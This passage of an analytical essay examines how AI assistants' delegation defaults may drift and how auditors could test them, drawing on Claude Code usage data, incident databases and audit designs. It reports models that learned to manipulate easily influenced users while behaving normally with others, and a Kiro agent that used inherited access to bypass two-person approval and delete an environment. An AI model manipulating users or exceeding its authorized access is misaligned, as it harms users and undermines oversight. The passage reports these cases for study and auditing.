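Researchers had already found this problem in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or articles people see. A recommender learns what a person likes from her clicks. But she can click only on what it shows her, and seeing more of something may change what she likes.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed in simulations that a learning system can raise its score by changing its users instead of predicting them better. Whether it did so depended partly on how the researchers trained it. The same incentive could affect a system that predicts how much users want to delegate. If developers score it on how often users leave its settings alone, it will score best with users who accept whatever it sets.

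*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to limit the effect. The researchers simulated users whose tastes could change and predicted how those tastes would develop under different recommenders. They penalized recommenders for moving users too far from the changes that seemed safe, and the penalized recommenders could still hold users' interest. With this method, someone has to decide which changes are safe. For delegation, a natural comparison would be how a person's wishes develop when the assistant never takes over a task without asking.

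A system that aims to satisfy the preferences a person ends up with can succeed by making her easier to satisfy. If it aims instead to satisfy the preferences she started with, it has to ignore what she has learned since. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) later compared eight possible goals in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

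Later work raised the same concern about language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were easy to influence, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the others. Averaging results over all users could therefore hide the manipulation.

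Evidence from real people is weaker. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site built to resemble YouTube, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that politically slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's opinions. The exposure was short, and political opinions may be firmer than preferences about who should answer a meeting request, but the result is a reason not to assume people adapt as readily as simulated users. None of these studies measured preferences about delegation.

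### What Claude Code users have done

Much of the public evidence about real use comes from Claude Code. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The default at the time was to approve each action by hand, so users had to choose automatic approval, and the increase can't be a result of inertia. Anthropic suggests that the increase reflects "a steady accumulation of trust" and that some users were adjusting the product to suit their preference for more independence.

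Standing permissions have spread as well. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent of these rules allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code and so gave the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

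This trend partly reflects how standing permissions work. A rule stays in the settings file until somebody removes it, so the share of people who have one can rise even if they write new rules no more often than before. A user who allowed Python commands one hurried afternoon in March would still count in June. The figures also don't measure whether users still want the rules they set.

Meanwhile, the agent's longest stretches of work between stops nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of the February report.

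Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt Claude more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is everything the agent does between two user messages. This is a sign of continued oversight, since people who had stopped caring would interrupt less. But part of the increase occurs because users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt to stop a bad action, while users who approve every action can refuse it at the prompt. The rates are also per turn, so if experienced users' turns contain about twice as many actions, they interrupt about as often per action as new users do.

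Users object even more often after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions from real users, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns but pushed back with a correction after about 46% of prompts. The correction rate was similar even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code, so these users were still paying attention. But most corrections tell the agent to do the work differently, and a person can correct a report many times without wanting to write it herself.

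### What the makers changed

In the second half of 2026, people at the companies changed the defaults. In March, Anthropic offered auto mode only as an option. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, a notice on the news site 9to5Mac. It became the default for most Claude apps in late October. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start all interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code in auto mode, whatever the plan.

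A user who had never chosen a mode received a notice and started in auto mode. A user who had chosen another mode might see a single prompt asking whether to switch, and one who had pinned her choice kept it. If a user does nothing now, an AI reviewer approves each action for her, whereas in February she approved each one herself. If automatic approval rises after August, the increase will therefore be much weaker evidence of what people want than the earlier one was.

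Anthropic justified the change mainly with its safety tests. It also read the broad standing permissions and the high approval rate as signs that manual review had become a habit. It noted that business customers who had adopted auto mode completed about 25% more sets of code changes. That figure measures output, and those customers had chosen the mode themselves, so it doesn't establish that other users wanted the same arrangement.

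Removing prompts also removes a source of correction. A company whose users answer dozens of prompts a day has a record of what they refuse, even if it is a poor one. When a reviewer answers instead, the company relies on the reviewer's blocks and on users' interruptions and complaints. If the reviewer wrongly allows something and the user doesn't notice, the company receives no objection. The confident system has the same problem, but here people decided to stop asking, and their decision affects a whole product.

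Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing permissions, so the new default added a check for users who had let every Python command run unchecked. The suspended permissions stay in the settings file and apply again if the user switches to another mode. A user can also write a rule requiring the agent to ask about a particular tool, and Anthropic says that no mode approves such a tool automatically.

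Other companies have moved in the same direction more cautiously. In October, GitHub (2026) released "assisted permissions" for its coding agent, Copilot. A language model evaluates each request, approves those that are clearly safe, and sends the rest to the user. Users have to select the mode, though a company's administrator can make it the default for new sessions. If the chosen default is unavailable or against company policy, the session starts with manual approval.

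A month earlier, GitHub had given Copilot the ability to approve proposed code changes, which a colleague normally does. This ability is off by default, and administrators decide whether to turn it on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). GitHub left the choice to its customers, as Amazon did with Kiro's AI reviewer.

These changes are good evidence that defaults can move quickly toward delegation, and that a company may use records of careless approval as a reason to move them. They are not evidence that a self-set personalized default has drifted, because the makers set these defaults for everyone, and no model estimated one person's wishes and loosened her settings accordingly.

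### What the incident records contain

Some failures build up over time without anybody changing a default. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. It classifies 56 as "accumulated behavioral drift", in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role or from what the user currently wants. In 44 incidents, authority that people had granted for one purpose gradually extended to others.

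In the first category, "drift" has a broader meaning than it does in a discussion of defaults. One case is an office vending business that a Claude agent ran for three weeks. Customers talked the agent into giving away goods and setting prices to zero until the business went broke. The agent moved away from its goal, but nobody had given it more freedom to act without being asked.

In December 2025 an Amazon engineer assigned the AI agent Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's access. According to Wang and colleagues, this let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate a software environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. The engineer's permissions hadn't changed, but an agent was now using them. A default can therefore come to allow more delegation while looking the same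 in the settings.

A related category covers 54 incidents in which people came to depend on a system emotionally, or for tasks and judgements they used to handle themselves. Most concerned chatbots, and only five involved systems working with high autonomy. In one of those five, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the last 37 minutes before a fatal crash, despite repeated warnings. Because Autopilot had performed well, he had adapted by no longer supervising it.

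The counts can't show how common any of this is. Wang and colleagues caution that the counts describe publicly reported cases, and they draw no conclusions from differences in size. They checked a sample of the records their search had passed over and found that about 8% belonged in the collection. The collection would also miss almost all ordinary over-delegation, because a deleted database gets into the news but nobody files a report when an assistant sends a polite birthday message that its owner would have liked to write.

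### Other explanations for the trend

People may be delegating more partly because improved models warrant it, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* offers some evidence of other causes. The longest stretches of work lengthened smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that existing models could already do more than people let them do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists three other likely causes: growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.

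If people were letting agents do less than the agents could do well, some of the increase may have been a correction rather than drift. But an agent's ability to do a task doesn't show that a person wants to give it up, so the gap between what agents can do and what they are used for is a poor measure of how much more people should delegate.

There is better evidence that delegation grows because of justified trust. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The agent took about five actions per message from users rated as novices at the task, compared with 12 for experts. The difference was smaller but still clear after the researchers controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. If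 delegation grew mainly because people had stopped thinking, those who understand the work best would probably delegate less.

On average, people also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Much of the delegation in these sessions was therefore of execution, which many people are glad to hand over. This evidence is limited because Claude judged each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by how precise the instructions were, and precise instructions may lead to longer stretches of work whatever the user knows. Being an expert at a task also differs from having used an agent many times.

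New and experienced users may also be different kinds of people, which weakens the comparison between them. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always approve everything automatically while the other 80 never do. If all 20 are still using the product after 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 are, the rate of automatic approval has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Those who wanted to check every step may have found the agent tiresome and left. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to rule this out.

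Even then, a rising level of delegation wouldn't show whether the cause was drift or justified trust. In the illustration, the person who wants 40% and ends up with 60% has the same total as someone who wanted 60% all along, and their logs could look much the same. Drift and justified trust differ in which tasks the assistant has taken over and in whether the person would choose the same settings from a different starting point. A company could test the second difference by assigning starting defaults at random.

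The evidence also comes mostly from programming, where mistakes are often easy to undo. Only a tiny fraction of the actions by agents in the February report had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outside recipients, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Programmers can also run tests to see whether the code works. The owner of an inbox has no comparable test for whether she would rather have written a letter herself, so she would probably reverse fewer unwanted delegations. In the illustration, the reversal rate largely determines how far the default drifts.

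## How to audit defaults that an AI sets about itself

A company that wanted to check its assistant for drift would probably start with its logs, which record users' settings and the assistant's actions. Suppose 70% of the people whose assistant confirmed meetings unasked from the start still have that setting a year later. The logs would look the same whether all 70% wanted the help or only 45% did and the other 25% just left the setting alone. To measure drift, the company would need to know what these people would have chosen if the assistant had started with a different setting.

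Logs are better at detecting actions that nobody authorized. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes grouping everything an agent does under the request that started it, and listing the kinds of tool and action it has used. An agent has drifted if this list grows without a recorded grant of wider authority, for example when the agent shares a file for the first time. This would catch many of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected in which an old permission spread to new purposes. But a self-set default can loosen without being detected this way, because the new default may itself count as a recorded grant. If an assistant notifies the user that it will now confirm meetings and the user does nothing, the log may contain an authorization for every message it sends.

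An auditor therefore has to vary the default and see what people do, or compare the default with a judgement the system hasn't influenced. Each of the five tests below takes one of these approaches.

### Randomizing the starting default

The auditor randomly assigns new users to three groups of, say, 2,000 people each. In the first group, the default is for the assistant to confirm meetings without asking. In the second, the default is for it to ask before each confirmation. People in the third group must choose one of these settings before using the feature. After a month, the auditor counts how many people in each group have the assistant set to confirm meetings without asking.

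| Group | Delegating after a month | Difference from the group that had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Started on "delegate" | 70% | +25 points |
| Started on "ask" | 30% | −15 points |
| Had to choose | 45% | |

Some of the 25-point difference could be chance. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/2,000 + 0.45 × 0.55/2,000) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 points, so the "delegate" default overshoots by roughly 22 to 28 points. That would count strongly against a company that cited the 70% as proof of what its users want.

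The table doesn't show that a predictor is biased, because some people keep any default they are given, and the "ask" default undershoots by 15 points. To test a personalized default, the auditor needs to take the people for whom the system recommends delegation, start a random half of them on that setting, and make the other half choose. If 90% of the first half keep delegation but only 60% of the second half choose it, about 30 in every 100 recommendations leave someone with delegation they wouldn't have chosen.

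A single overshoot also doesn't show drift over time, so the auditor would have to repeat the experiment every few months. If the assistant improves and people want more help, the share who choose delegation should rise too, and the overshoot needn't change. If the overshoot grows from 25 points to 35, the default has moved further than the change in people's choices explains.

Under plausible assumptions, the methods in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) can identify the preferences of people who choose the same option however the choice is presented. In the example, 30% delegate even when the default is "ask", and 30% have the assistant ask even when the default is "delegate". If nobody rejects an option merely because it is the default, these 60% would choose the same option under either default, and half of them prefer to delegate.

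The other 40% keep whatever they start with. Without the third group, the auditor would know only that between 30% and 70% of all users want to delegate. Since 45% delegate when they have to choose, people who follow the default but want to delegate must make up 15% of all users, or 37.5% of those who follow the default. An auditor who assumed that people who follow the default want the same things as everyone else would have estimated 50%. Goldin and Reck therefore stress that extending the results to a whole population requires knowing how people's preferences relate to how strongly the presentation affects them.

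The choosing group's answers are also an imperfect measure of what people would prefer on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so choosing between options and rating them can give different results. The auditor should therefore vary the wording and order of the menu, and ask again after people have seen a month of the assistant's work. If the share choosing delegation ranges from 45% to 55% depending on the wording, the overshoot could be from 15 to 25 points, before allowing for chance.

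The menu should also separate the parts of a task. Wheeler and colleagues recommend letting users control execution, collaboration, leadership and authority separately. An audit that only counts how many people "delegate" could miss a default that works well for drafting but gives the AI too much control over sending.

### Comparing the two kinds of error

To test whether a predictor leans toward delegation, the auditor can take a random sample of its predictions, have users review the cases without seeing what it predicted, and count the over-delegation and under-delegation errors. Complaints are a poor substitute, because users notice needless questions more easily than unwanted actions.

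Suppose the review finds 160 wrong predictions, of which 120 are over-delegation errors. If both kinds were equally likely, the auditor would expect 80 of each, with a standard deviation of

√(160 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3.

The result is 40 errors, or more than six standard deviations, above the expected number. Chance would produce an imbalance this large less than once in a billion such samples.

That calculation treats every error as independent, but several may come from the same person. If 20 people contributed eight errors each, and the correlation between one person's errors was 0.3, the standard deviation would rise to about 11. The result would still be 3.6 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance would remain a poor explanation.

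But the imbalance could have an innocent cause, because over-delegation errors can occur only when a person wants to keep a task, and under-delegation errors only when she wants help. The table shows two ways to get the same 160 errors from 1,000 predictions.

| What users wanted | Cases | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to keep tasks: keep | 750 | 120 | 16% |
| Mostly to keep tasks: delegate | 250 | 40 | 16% |
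| An even mix: keep | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| An even mix: delegate | 500 | 40 | 8% |

The auditor should compare error rates, not just counts, because the counts also depend on how many tasks users wanted to keep and how many they wanted to delegate. If they wanted to keep most of them, the predictor was equally reliable for both kinds of task and over-delegated more only because it had more chances to. If they wanted to keep half, it was wrong three times as often about the tasks they wanted to keep as about the others.

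A predictor may also be designed to make the less harmful error more often. Suppose it can only act or hold back, with a loss of *L* if it wrongly acts and *U* if it wrongly holds back. It should act when the probability that the person wants help is above *L*/(*L* + *U*). If wrongly holding back is three times as bad, that threshold is 25%, and most of a well-designed predictor's errors may be over-delegation. This might be reasonable for sorting newsletters, which a user can easily move back, but hard to defend for sending email, where wrongly acting is usually the worse error.

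The auditor should have the company state *L* and *U* for each kind of action before the review, so that it can't invent convenient values afterwards. She can also sort the errors by severity. Armesto and Kolb require that an agent's confidence threshold never fall as actions become more severe, so if the predictor judges mild and serious cases equally well, its over-delegation rate shouldn't be higher for the serious ones. A predictor that over-delegates as often with letters to clients as with newsletters probably isn't weighing *L* and *U* properly.

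### Using a predictor with no stake

The auditor can test whether a company's predictor favors delegation more than the evidence warrants by comparing it with a predictor that is independent of the company's interests. Both should receive the same histories and the same record of the assistant's reliability. Each predictor picks one of the four inbox settings for each user, and the users choose for themselves without seeing either prediction.

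*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar structure, in which 296 people chose between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI. One AI used a person's earlier choices to predict what she would choose in 13 new pairs of lotteries, and another used her instructions. The researchers could then compare both predictions with her actual choices. An audit of delegation could compare the company's predictor with one that reads only what each user has written about the work she wants to hand over.

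Suppose the two predictors disagree about 200 of 1,000 users, and the company's predictor recommends the looser setting for 130 of them. If neither predictor leaned further toward delegation, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance is again a poor explanation. The users' own choices then show whether those recommendations were right. If most of the 130 chose the looser setting, the company's predictor was usually right. If 90 of them chose the tighter one, it was usually wrong in the direction that earns the company more, which would count against it.

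Such a result wouldn't reveal the cause, which could be the company's revenue, the model's training or a poor method. Models from different companies tend to overestimate AI agents in the same way, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. A simple statistical model, fitted to the careful choices of paid volunteers, would be less likely to share that error if used as the comparison predictor.

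### Withdrawing tasks

Users' reactions to losing a delegated task can also show what they want. For each user, the auditor randomly picks some of the tasks the assistant handles and has the assistant hand them back. The assistant must tell users when it does this. If it silently stopped answering a user's clients, for example, they would be left waiting for replies. The auditor then counts how many users turn the help back on.

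Suppose an assistant stops confirming meetings on behalf of 1,000 people, and 600 of them turn the feature back on within a month. The other 400 look content in the logs, but some may want the help and not have got round to asking for it, so the auditor makes them choose at the end of the month. If 100 of them choose to have the assistant confirm their meetings, then 700 people wanted the help, and 100 of those had spent the whole month with a setting they wouldn't have picked. A high number of such people would count against the default.

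In *Discussion*, a comment on a study of subscriptions, Strulov-Shlain distinguishes two reasons why people don't cancel: acting takes effort, or they aren't paying attention. The same reasons could keep people from restoring a task. An auditor could separate them by showing everyone a prominent notice and giving a random half a button that restores the task with one click. If many more people with the button restore it, effort was stopping the others.

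A request for help can also reflect lost skill, so the auditor could ask again after the person has practiced for two weeks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests occasionally giving people tasks that would otherwise go to an AI, to maintain their skills. Regularly withdrawing the AI's help could both maintain skills and serve the audit.

### Letting standing permissions expire

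A permission that lasts until someone revokes it is much like a subscription that renews automatically. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card payment data to study ten subscription services. When a bank replaces a customer's card, for example because it has expired, the customer has to actively renew the subscription. *Netflix and bill* (Harford, 2023) reports that the study's working-paper version found that cancellations rose from 2% in a typical month to at least 8% in a month when a card was replaced.

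Retention then returned to its earlier trend, according to NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*. This suggests that replacing a card mainly led people who had already stopped wanting the service to cancel. Einav and colleagues estimate that the obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue on average, for a given set of initial subscribers. Inertia may be even stronger for free permissions, because they have no monthly charge to give people a reason to cancel.

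The auditor lets a random half of standing permissions expire and leaves the rest in place. The test should include only permissions that the assistant has used recently, since people may not renew others simply because they no longer need them. If people renewed 65% of the expired permissions while 98% of the rest remained in place, inertia would account for about 33 percentage points of the apparent support.

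The comparison is more informative if the auditor separates permissions that users wrote from those the system set. If users renew 85% of their own but only 55% of the system's, the 30-point difference is evidence against the system's defaults in particular. The auditor would need to compare permissions for similar kinds of action, since users may write permissions mainly for tasks they feel strongly about.

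A renewal request is a permission prompt, and people approve most of those. The auditor should therefore list what the assistant did with each permission and leave no option preselected. She could also include one permission the user never had, as Anthropic did with its planted command. If many people "renew" it, their other renewals are weak evidence of what they want. Approving the decoy must have no effect, and the auditor should tell users about the decoy afterwards.

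Expiry can also be a permanent safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues would allow standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks. In high-stakes settings, they would give an agent access only when it needed it and only for the length of the task, sometimes with a person's approval. The system would automatically revoke permissions if the agent's reputation score fell suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious. They also say people should be able to withdraw consent at any time, though "subject to agreement terms or exit penalties". For a personal assistant, an exit penalty would defeat the purpose by giving people another reason to leave an unwanted permission in place.

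*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) goes further and ties an agent's authority to current evidence that the agent deserves it. A new model, tool or memory, or a change in the agent's surroundings, can invalidate that evidence. The agent's authority may then shrink, and can recover when new evidence supports it. For example, if an agent's trading limit falls while an approved order is queued, the system rejects the order and requires a new approval. Shajari tested the design only in a simulated trading system.

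A model update is a natural time for a default that the assistant set about itself to expire, since the user formed her view of the assistant from an earlier version. But the conditions in both proposals mostly concern whether an agent is safe and reliable. An assistant with a perfect record on both could keep sending birthday messages that its user would rather write herself, and neither a reputation score nor a security alarm would detect that. Permissions therefore also need an expiry date that doesn't depend on the agent's performance.

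### A budget for changing what people want

All five tests compare a default with a person's wishes, but an assistant may change those wishes. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much it may do so. They compare how a person's preferences develop with the assistant and how they would have developed under a baseline, which is some other way of treating her. The divergence at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(expected preferences with the assistant, expected preferences under the baseline),

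where *d* is a measure of distance. The assistant is acceptable if it meets two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step.

*B* is a budget for the total divergence over the whole period, and *δ* is a cap on the divergence at any one step. For delegation, the preference could be the percentage of task types a person wants to hand over, and the distance could be the difference in percentage points. Suppose *B* is 12 and *δ* is 3.

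| Divergence by month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Sudden change | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The gradual change stays within the budget but exceeds the cap in month 4, even though it never moves more than one point in a month. The sudden change meets both conditions, even though all of it happens in the first month. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. To limit speed, an auditor would have to cap the difference between one month's divergence and the next.

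A lasting change also counts against the budget again every month, so a one-point divergence uses up 12 points in a year. *B* therefore makes sense only for a stated period.

Nobody can observe one person's preferences both with and without the assistant, so the auditor would have to estimate the divergence by comparing randomly assigned groups. One group would use the assistant, the other would have the baseline, and both would choose from the same menu every few months. For preferences that can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest comparing what people would do in a fixed situation. The auditor should also look at how widely the choices vary, because an assistant that made half its users want more delegation and the other half want less might show no divergence on average.

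Choosing the baseline is harder. Suppose that after a year, people with the self-set assistant want to delegate 60% of task types, people whose assistant always asks want to delegate 50%, and people with no assistant want to delegate 40%. If the cap on the difference from the baseline is 15 points, the self-set assistant passes when compared with the assistant that always asks but fails when compared with no assistant. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and might be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor for an educational system. For email, a company could argue for a human secretary.

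They also acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as discrimination or addiction. For example, an employee might want to answer every message herself, even at midnight, because her manager expects it. An assistant that helped her stop would use up the budget even though she was better off.

The formula counts changes that people make for good reasons, such as justified trust in the assistant, as well as those they make for bad ones. Kanwal and Tran propose a separate condition that the person should, at the end, endorse how things went. An assistant that had gradually made the person easier to satisfy would meet that condition, so a limit on influence is also useful. Together, the two could identify cases worth investigating, such as a large shift that people say they regret. A large shift that people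 endorse would still be ambiguous. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the cap, the distance measure and the baseline for others to set, and they report no experiment.

### What the tests cost users

Randomizing defaults means knowingly giving some people settings they don't want. In the example with 2,000 people per group, the "delegate" default leaves about 500 people with an assistant that sends messages they would have preferred to approve first. Some of those messages could embarrass them or lose them a client.

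A smaller experiment would reduce the harm. With about 180 people per group, the margin of error would be roughly 10 points, which is small enough to detect a 25-point overshoot. About 45 people would have the unwanted setting. The auditor needs thousands of people only to measure small overshoots or to compare different kinds of user.

She could also limit the experiment to actions that people can undo, such as filing messages, but the results might not apply to more serious ones. For serious actions, she could include only two groups, people who start on "ask" and people who have to choose, so that nobody gets delegation without requesting it. That would measure how much help people miss under a cautious default, but not how many would put up with a permissive one. Reviewing errors and comparing predictors are safer for such actions because neither requires changing anyone's default.

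Asking for consent protects people but may bias the result. Users who volunteer for a study of their settings probably pay more attention to them than other users do, so the overshoot measured among volunteers is likely to be lower than the overshoot among users in general.

### Who should run the audit

The provider could run these tests most easily because it controls the defaults and holds the data, but it also has the conflict of interest that makes an audit necessary. It could word the menu to favour delegation, stop a trial when the results suit it or publish only the good results. Publishing the full plan in advance would make this harder, but outsiders would still have to trust the provider's numbers.

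Besides a copy of the logs, an outside evaluator would need to be able to assign defaults, see what the predictor recommended and ask users what they wanted. To protect the private mail in the histories, the evaluator could run its analysis on the provider's computers and take away only totals.

Feng and colleagues propose that such an evaluator issue an "autonomy certificate", which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The evaluator could be a government body, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The evaluator would run its own private tests before granting the certificate. Because the certificate covers one agent in one setting, the developer would have to renew it after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

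Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by while the agent attempts a set of tasks, at first without help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the user gradually becomes more involved until it succeeds, and the least involvement that works sets the level. This measures how much help an agent needs, which isn't the same as how much say a person wants. An assistant that could write a flawless letter of condolence alone would get the highest level on that task, however much say the user wanted in it.

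A certificate could still show that no default exceeds a ceiling, but not whether the defaults below the ceiling suit their users. A learned default also changes with each user's history, even when the model and tools stay the same. The issuer would therefore have to certify the method that sets the defaults and regularly repeat tests like the five above.

Auditors of these defaults could model their paperwork on earlier work on "nudges", design features that influence people's choices without removing any options. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) provides a basis for independent audits of social media and video games. The auditor's questions include whether the company keeps a catalogue of its nudges, whether an AI system creates them for individual children, whether anyone has looked for unintentional ones, and whether the screen shows when nudging is happening.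 A similar notice in an email assistant could say that a model chose the current setting and that the user can change it.

Most of the framework's questions are about documents and procedures, so a company could answer them well and still have a default that overshoots by 25 points. The framework was presented as a starting point that still needed testing in practice.

Standards bodies were already working on the subject when the framework came out. ISO's draft international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, contains requirements for designing such nudges responsibly. The German standards body's listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives a public comment period of July 3 to September 3, 2026. IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* would require organizations to produce evidence that they had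 taken adequate steps to prevent harm. Neither draft creates a legal duty by itself. The Estonian listing for the ISO draft, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives "None" under directives or regulations.

Users can contribute evidence that nobody else has, but they can't do the whole audit. Salerno and colleagues found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see, and that how closely people monitor agents depends partly on time and fatigue. A single user also can't see what the assistant recommends to other people. But she can run a small version of the withdrawal test by switching every task to "ask" for two weeks and then restoring only the help she misses.
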